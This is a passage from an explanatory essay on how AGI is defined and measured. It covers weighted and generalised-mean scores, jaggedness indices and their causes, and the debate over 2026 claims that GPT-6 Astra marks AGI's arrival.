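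The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Its score would rise to 68% if those three abilities counted for half of the total, and fall to 46% if they counted for a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and say they chose equal weights to favour breadth.

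They also warn that the total can mislead. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90% but have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the score. Seven months before the definition came out, Hendrycks and two co-authors had been more sceptical, writing in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that abilities will not arrive together and that AGI therefore has "no clear finish line". They advised governments to watch a few dangerous abilities instead, such as expert virology and sophisticated cyberattacks.

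### Averages that penalise weak spots

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence should mean adequate ability across the board, and replaces the average with a family of formulas called generalised means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. At p = 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

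To see how much this matters, suppose we test an even system and an uneven one on five abilities, with 100 as the human level. The even system scores 70 on each, and the uneven system scores 100, 100, 100, 40 and 10. The harmonic mean of the uneven system's scores, for example, is 5 ÷ (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/40 + 1/10) = 5 ÷ 0.155, or about 32.

| Rule | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
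| Ordinary average | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 53 |
| Harmonic mean | 70 | 32 |
| Lowest score | 70 | 10 |
| Abilities at human level | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The two systems have the same ordinary average, and the even one does better in the three rows below it. But if "human-level" means matching people at most things, only the uneven system qualifies, because the even one doesn't match people at anything.

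Fourati applied the formula to the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. That total drops to 50% at p = 0.5, to 16% at p = 0 and to almost zero at p = −1. Fourati then averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a single score for each model, 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% figure depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so Fourati replaces a zero with one millionth of the human level. If the replacement were one hundredth instead, GPT-5 would score about 39%, even though no memory test could distinguish between those two values.

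A small improvement to the weakest ability can have an equally large effect. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average rises only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean jumps from 16% to about 55%, which by that measure closes nearly half of the remaining distance to AGI.

These rules also depend on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 gets 60% for auditory processing because it recognises speech well. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the separate hearing skills, the figure falls almost to zero, because GPT-5 scored nothing for rhythm or musical judgement. If we divided the abilities finely enough, every human would also score zero, since everyone completely lacks some skill.

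How strict the rule should be depends on the work. If a job needs every ability at once, like running a company department for a year, the weakest ability may well decide the outcome, so a low p is appropriate. A system that proves theorems does not need a sense of rhythm, so even the ordinary average is too harsh for that job. Fourati offers 24% as a more faithful measure partly because GPT-5 also did badly on a hard test of abstract reasoning, scoring 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other.

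### Level with skilled adults on most tasks

Google DeepMind's best-known scheme rates systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general, without averaging (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*). A general system is at level 1, "Emerging", if it does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", requires it to do at least as well as the median skilled adult, and level 3, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile of skilled adults. A system at level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone.

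Morris and colleagues rate a system at a given level only if it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level, but were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics, so the group rated them as Emerging AGI. They consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI. As Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, they still said in their 2025 update that no system had reached it.

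The word "most" allows uneven systems to pass this rule. The invented system that scored 100, 100, 100, 40 and 10 would pass if each ability covered an equal share of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which adopts the Competent level as its definition of AGI, concludes that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. On this definition, no system is ever likely to be human-level in the sense of resembling a typical person.

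The scheme has only two grades of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. These levels would at least distinguish a system that passes 55% of tasks from one that passes 95%.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tasks. Most adults know no Finnish, so almost any language model translates it better than the median adult, but the model may still be worse than the median translator. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. Todd defends this by arguing that employers hire people who specialise in a job, not people picked at random. Burnell and colleagues instead propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

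Burnell and colleagues also use a stricter rule for combining abilities. They list ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), and ask whether a system beats the median person, or reaches the 99th percentile, on all ten. They expect a system with a serious weakness in one faculty to fail at some things that most people can do.

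Most people would fail the easier of these two tests. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would pass.

### Measuring the unevenness itself

Instead of forcing a jagged profile into one verdict, we can measure how jagged it is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index for this. They first put every task on a common scale by asking how far the model is from the human average, counted in human standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread out.) For a model's score x, a human average μ and a human standard deviation σ,

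z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 means the model equals the average person, and a z of 1 puts it ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Morris and colleagues then clip extreme values, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise one task at which a computer is millions of times better than a person could swamp all the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

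J = √( Σ(z′ − m)² / N )

where z′ is a clipped value, m is the average of the clipped values and N is the number of tasks. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people at everything.

One example uses two of Google's models and two tests, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
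|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-values average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from that average, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's average is 1.38 and its J is 0.91. It did better than 2.5 Pro on both tests, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles, where 2.5 Pro was weaker, than on mathematics.

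Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method. Two tasks cannot describe a model's whole profile, and the index here is just half the distance between their z-scores. The comparison groups also differ, because the human mathematics scores come from competition entrants. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would have a much higher z in mathematics and probably a larger index.

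The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score gives a z of only 2.50 on the 15-question mathematics competition and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore have an index of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure. Some of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may have occurred because the mathematics score had almost no room left to rise.

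Clipping can even reverse the trend. Suppose a system has z-values of 4 and −1, and its successor has 12 and 2. Clipping reduces both the 4 and the 12 to 3, so the index falls from 2 to 0.5. Without clipping, it rises from 2.5 to 5. Both results are correct, because the successor no longer has a weakness relative to people, but its two abilities are further apart. The clipped index suits someone who wants to know whether a system still needs human help, but would mislead someone worried about extreme abilities.

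### Is the unevenness shrinking?

Evidence about 2026 models is piecemeal. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems, and in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The available results come from separate tests, some of which show weaknesses disappearing quickly while others show them persisting.

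Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes rapid gains in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025. TinyFish (2026), an AI company, contrasts two of the survey's results. The best score on a test of ordinary computer tasks rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, close to the human figure of 72%. But a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. TinyFish concludes that this unevenness is not obviously shrinking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds from the same survey that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, although most current definitions of AGI leave out physical work.

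Models from late 2026 still fail at some office work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark in which AI agents handle clients' tax affairs, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. But we can't tell whether these low pass rates reflect a weakness relative to people or just very strict marking without scores for human tax advisers under the same rule.

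The clearest evidence of an unchanged pattern concerns long tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with the length it completes 50% of the time. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the ratio of the first length to the second would be about 0.3. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit the 0.3 pattern, but the ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards and 0.04 for people. If we fit a Weibull curve, a standard reliability curve, to these ratios, then at ten times their own 50% lengths, a recent model would complete about 3% of tasks and a person about 21%.

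Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% length rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, while the ratio hardly changed. Models got much better at long tasks, but the way they fail at them did not become more human. This supports the idealisation view's claim that AI does not develop by approaching the human pattern. It is weaker evidence that models will stay below people at any particular task, because at this rate of growth the length at which they become unreliable would soon exceed that of most projects.

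### Where the unevenness comes from

Mineault and colleagues blame missing training data. Language models learn from writing, which records the results of thinking much better than the thinking itself. People rarely write down how they noticed they were stuck or why they switched approaches. Abilities that leave few traces in text therefore stay weak. The researchers' example is an app for practising simple chess endings. The leading models of late 2025 could write hundreds of lines of working code to display the board and let users drag the pieces, but they often filled the app with impossible positions. The app had already loaded a chess library that could have checked each position, but Claude Code, a programming agent, failed repeatedly without using it. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would have checked that the positions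 made sense.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, trace a model's uneven abilities to its training. Abilities that help the model reduce its errors on the training goal get most of the pressure to improve, and those that hardly affect these errors get very little. With a fixed amount of training, extra pressure on one ability leaves less for the others, unless they share some machinery. Shu and Wei predict that a bigger model trained on the same narrow goal will still be uneven, but that adding a goal for a neglected ability, such as long-term planning, will revive that ability.

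Their main theorem is meant to show that concentrated pressure must produce uneven gains, but the proof has a gap. It assumes only that the gain from each unit of pressure lies somewhere between a minimum and a maximum. Suppose one ability receives 1 unit of pressure and another receives 2, and each unit can add anything from 1 to 2 points. Both abilities could then gain 2 points. Uneven pressure still makes uneven gains likely, but the proof does not show that they must occur.

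*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows something like this mechanism in a system small enough to check completely. Tsiokos trained small neural networks on an artificial game in which each board has four weights distributed among five slots. The network has to predict the odds for the next board, which depend on a hidden switch. A high total in the first slot turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. To predict well, the network has to add up the weights in the first slot and remember the switch's state, but it can ignore the other four slots.

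Tsiokos then used a simple statistical classifier to try to read the five totals from the networks' internal activity. It recovered the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10%. The networks had learned addition unevenly, doing it well only where the game rewarded it.

The networks' predictions were uneven too. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were wrong by about 0.25. That is the full difference between the probabilities with the switch on and off, so in these cases a network was predicting as if the switch were in the wrong position. The networks also tended to misjudge boards whose totals were close to the cut-offs between low, middling and high.

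Even training the networks to calculate the totals did not eliminate the problem. Feeding the learned totals into the prediction reduced the number of misjudged boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17, but some failures remained even with exact totals. In another test, Tsiokos took a part of the network that added perfectly and trained it further on prediction alone, and a single update made it inexact. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. The networks were tiny, and training a language model on the whole internet rewards accurate addition far more.

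### Will the unevenness last?

If jaggedness comes from gaps in what training covers, its future depends on how developers fill them. Gans's model describes the pessimistic case, in which scaling makes AI more reliable but no more even. It compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge resting on pylons. The AI answers questions between two pylons by interpolating, which is riskier the further apart they are. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, which makes every span safer, but the person still spends 80% of the walk on the long ones.

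That conclusion depends on new knowledge arriving everywhere in the same proportion. Developers can do better if they know where the gaps are. An engineer with just three extra pylons could divide the 8-metre span into four spans of 2 metres and make the whole bridge even. A system can also be good enough while still uneven. With Gans's numbers, a walker who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would be unsafe on the original bridge but safe everywhere on the doubled one, which is exactly as uneven.

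In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go through GPT-5's weak areas one by one and argue that developers will fill the gaps. Khoja also co-wrote the ten-ability definition. On a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% between May 2024 and August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. When researchers described visual puzzles to the top models in words instead of showing them pictures, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher, which suggests that they could reason well enough but saw poorly. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix almost everything except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

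Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would be remarkable but could still be uneven. A model with full marks for nine abilities and 60% for the tenth would score 96%. Because the test only measures abilities up to the level of a proficient adult, it can't measure how far the model's best abilities exceed people's.

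Morris and Altman's group at DeepMind expect jaggedness to last, but they also consider that it may belong only to the present stage of AI, and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was still bad at. Such a system would have to be good at noticing its own weaknesses and learning new skills, which are among the abilities that Mineault and colleagues find missing. Once a system had these abilities, its other weaknesses might disappear quickly.

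### A floor with spikes

Morris and colleagues keep the concept of AGI despite jaggedness. They propose treating it as a capability floor, the level a system reaches even on its worst tasks, with spikes of much greater ability above it. They argue that it is useful to track this floor as it rises because dangerous projects rarely depend on a single skill. An attack on a computer network may need planning and specialist knowledge as well as coding, so a system with a higher floor has a better chance of combining them.

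But they also warn that watching the floor alone could leave people unprepared, because a highly jagged system could transform parts of society long before its floor reached the level of AGI. For example, a sudden improvement at finding software flaws could endanger power grids and banks, even if the system remained poor at everything else. A spike in coding could speed up AI research, since much of that work is engineering. They think a system probably needs some minimum of memory and planning before a spike has large effects, but that minimum could be well below human level.

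Jaggedness could also affect jobs. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that a very jagged system is more likely to work alongside people, who would still be needed for whatever it does badly. A smooth system, they suggest, might replace hardly anyone until it became cheaper than human workers, and then replace many at once. If they are right, two systems with the same average ability could affect employment very differently, and a date for AGI based on that average would not predict those effects.

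The floor idea faces the same difficulty as Fourati's strict averages. The jaggedness paper describes AGI as a floor "across all skills", while *Levels of AGI* requires a given level on most tasks. A system that was hopeless at a fifth of all tasks could meet the *Levels of AGI* requirement but would fall below the floor. No person reaches a floor across all skills either. To use it as a target, someone would have to list the skills that count and say how badly a system may do at the worst of them.

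## Why do people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived?

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived mainly because they judge the same systems by different definitions, and the most prominent announcements came with no definition. Hardly anyone disputes what the models did. Uneven abilities make the disagreement worse, because a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

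### From "already here" to "human-level"

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay saying that AGI was already here. Their evidence, as Musser describes it, was that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A chess program only plays chess, but a model trained to predict text could also summarise a letter or correct a short piece of code. This standard requires a system to handle many kinds of task, but not to do them well. Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first models that handled language, because he thinks language makes everything else possible.

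Ben Goertzel disagrees that AGI has arrived. He told Musser that Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is weak, because most definitions of AGI require a machine only to match people. The second is more serious, but only for someone who thinks AGI requires creativity.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully that it does. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarises their reasoning and collects replies.

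Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one, since humans have it and pocket calculators don't. They also think we should judge a machine's intelligence as we judge another person's, from what it says and does, without examining how it works inside. Current models often perform like experts in many fields, which is more than we ask of any single person.

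They then argue that the usual objections set a higher bar for machines than for people. Language models don't act on their own initiative, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, if we think of it as giving accurate answers only when asked. The models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year.

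Some respondents at Daily Nous find gaps in this argument. Daniel Story points out that the definition refers to human tasks, yet the group dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling a body counts as cognitive, an alien that communicated only by radio might be very intelligent and still fail at almost everything humans do. The group could fix the definition by excluding physical skills, but they would then be choosing which tasks count, like everyone else who has tried to define AGI. Will Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The comparison with the Oracle doesn't answer this view, because anyone who holds it would deny that the Oracle was *generally* intelligent.

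Like Chollet, Tim Maudlin denies that a gigantic table of stored responses would be intelligent, however good its answers. He thinks we rightly credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are built like us, so it isn't biased to consider how a machine works. This seems correct as a point about evidence, but it doesn't show that language models lack intelligence. They are far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation, so they must be working out their answers somehow. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can perform well, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

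Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and colleagues assume humans have general intelligence, an assumption that matters more for the idealisation view. They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI, so their article has little to change the mind of anyone who thinks human abilities are a specialised bundle. *Turing cycles* (2026), another philosopher's reply, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

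### Two announcements without a definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not say which definition he meant. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. When someone asked whether his statement was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

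Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This criterion depends on what most people consider AGI. He also told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026). He particularly emphasised Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, without special connections to each program.

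OpenAI already had the economic definition in its charter, and Brockman could have presented evidence that Astra meets it. People could have challenged that evidence, but they would at least have known what to look for.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on 6 September. He wrote that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra, and promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He did not define AGI either.

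Huang had used one in March, when he made the same claim about earlier systems. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, explains that the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation, he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call between the two announcements, he dismissed the idea of AGI as a milestone and said that it had already arrived for certain tasks, though most definitions would class "AGI for certain tasks" as narrow AI.

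Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But critics can change definitions too. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the market research firm Forrester, notes that Marcus helped Hendrycks develop the ten-ability definition, then judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet he had made. Forrester thinks several of those tasks would require something closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

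Both companies had commercial reasons to announce AGI. Nvidia sells the chips that train these models, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These motives are a good reason to give the announcements little weight as testimony, though they don't make them false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said it was "sort of" here.

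### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with previously proposed tests for AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no test is generally accepted. The candidates include Turing's imitation game (in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation), an employment test, a robot student test and a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

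Nobody had tried Astra on many of these. Its available scores included 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Without an agreed pass mark, neither score would settle whether AGI had arrived.

The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable, unreleased model generated the proof and that it then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny when the AGI Society made its comparison. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

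Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. It consists of unfamiliar, turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. People can solve every game. The best-known models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

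ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for Astra because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, used two wrappers. A wrapper, or harness, is the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves to the game. With the standard wrapper, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other wrapper also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to save space. The table gives the scores at different settings for how much reasoning the model does.

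| Reasoning setting | Standard wrapper | Wrapper that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same games. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost perfectly at every setting, so working out the rules can't have been the main difficulty. With the standard wrapper, it apparently lost track of things that it had failed to write down. (The second wrapper changed two things at once, so the scores don't show how much each of them helped.)

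To see how this affects judgements about a model's abilities, imagine someone who plays an unfamiliar board game but forgets everything after each move except what is in their notebook. They might lose because they take bad notes, even if they would easily master the game with a normal memory. Losing would show that they can't play well under those conditions, but not that they can't understand the game.

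The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 could remember their earlier moves, so 99.9% seems the fairer figure for comparing how well Astra and people learn the games. With its reasoning preserved and at the maximum setting, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal help. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard wrapper, a view that includes good note-taking as part of the ability.

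If a system solves games it has never seen, its model and software together can solve them, but if it fails, the fault may lie with either the model or the software around it (the wrapper). With a pass mark of 95%, for example, "Astra" would have passed with one wrapper and failed with the other. Anyone who claims that Astra has reached AGI therefore has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the whole product.

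ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life. Walsh similarly told Information Age that the test measures one part of intelligence. He doubts that any single test could cover all of it, and is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

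### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but only technology that fell short of AGI. The two companies therefore needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) follows their attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

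Kahn recounts that press reports at first said OpenAI's non-profit board would decide whether AGI had been achieved. A later agreement reportedly used the $100 billion profit threshold, which came from the maximum total profits that OpenAI's early investors were entitled to receive. Mediocre technology could meet that standard if it made enough money, and a brilliant system would fail it if its owner gave it away. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to end after 2030.

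On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced this arrangement with fixed dates. Under the terms they jointly announced (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggers anything in a contract.

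This history is good evidence that AGI makes a bad legal trigger. OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, and they tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel of experts to decide whether AGI had arrived before giving up on the question. But it is weak evidence that AGI is unreal. Legislators set adulthood at a fixed birthday because age is easier to check than maturity, and nobody infers from this that maturity doesn't exist. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate, since the new agreement lets OpenAI sell its products through Microsoft's competitors.

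### A fuzzy cloud or a vague border?

The table lists some views on whether AGI has arrived and the standard behind each. It includes the view of Demis Hassabis, who said in October 2026 that AGI was still two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Earlier that year he had listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems.

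| Who | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Does many things it was not directly trained to do | Arrived by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Does almost all human cognitive tasks, judged by behaviour | Arrived by February 2026 |
| Huang, in March 2026 | Builds a company worth $1 billion | Arrived |
| Huang, in September 2026 | None stated | Arrived with Astra |
| Brockman | Whatever most people would accept | Arriving around now |
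| Walsh | Matches all human cognitive abilities | Very doubtful |
| Hassabis | Has all the cognitive abilities that humans have | 2028 or 2029 |

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains this pattern by comparing AGI to a fuzzy cloud, because the term covers a range of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI could do little more than filter spam or read postcodes, every version of AGI was so far away that the differences hardly mattered, and a vague term was good enough.

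Toner thinks today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others', so the term no longer has a clear meaning. One person may use it for a 2025 chatbot with some tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and another for a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a graduate, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But its abilities improved unevenly, so systems have met some definitions and not others. Toner would have retired the term in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but not human-level, and recommends using more specific milestones instead.

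Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that this vagueness doesn't make AGI incoherent. He compares it to the San Francisco Bay Area, which is a coherent place even though it is vague when a traveller has arrived there. Two passengers driving in from the east might disagree about whether they are there yet, but both know that Oakland is in the Bay Area, so they will agree once they reach it.

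The comparison is a good reply to the charge that AGI is incoherent, but Toner objects only that the concept has stopped being useful at our present distance from AGI. She says that fuzzy concepts such as love and justice can be useful. Irving's travellers illustrate her point too. If they told a friend "we've arrived" at the edge of the Bay Area, the friend would learn very little, and naming the nearest town would be more helpful.

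The comparison could also fail because the definitions of AGI may not share a middle that AI will reach soon. People dispute the edges of the Bay Area but agree on its middle, and anyone who keeps driving towards it will get there soon. If Agüera y Arcas means generality at any level and someone else means consciousness, they have different destinations in mind, and AI could reach one without ever reaching the other.

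### Phlogiston and word processors

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks AGI cannot be reached because "general intelligence" refers to nothing real. Vallor compares it to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things released. Phlogiston explained some facts about fire, but oxygen explained them better, and chemists concluded that phlogiston had never existed. Vallor argues that scientists can now explain intelligent behaviour better with a range of separate capabilities than with general intelligence.

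If Vallor is right, general intelligence, like phlogiston, does not exist, and it makes no sense to ask whether Astra has it. The disagreement over Astra is poor evidence for this view, because people also disagree about when real things arrive, such as spring, and many chemists once agreed that phlogiston existed. Supporting Vallor's view would take evidence that the separate capabilities explain everything a general factor was supposed to explain, which company announcements do not provide.

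4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on a physics blog, accepts much of Vallor's argument but denies that it rules out AGI. Its example is the word processor. Word processing, which combines typing, editing, layout and much else, isn't a natural category in any scientific theory. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and word processors changed offices enormously. AGI could be a similar product, one that covers so many intellectual tasks that people use it instead of hiring someone. It wouldn't have to cover every task, just as word processors changed secretarial work without taking over all of it.

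This keeps AGI as a target but not as a *natural* one, since the tasks would belong together because employers need them together, not because one underlying ability produces them. People can also observe AGI's arrival, at least roughly, by checking whether employers have stopped hiring people for a wide range of intellectual work. Neither Brockman nor Huang offered evidence of this kind. The remaining weakness is the phrase "so many", since someone still has to say how many tasks are enough.

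### Would more evidence end the argument?

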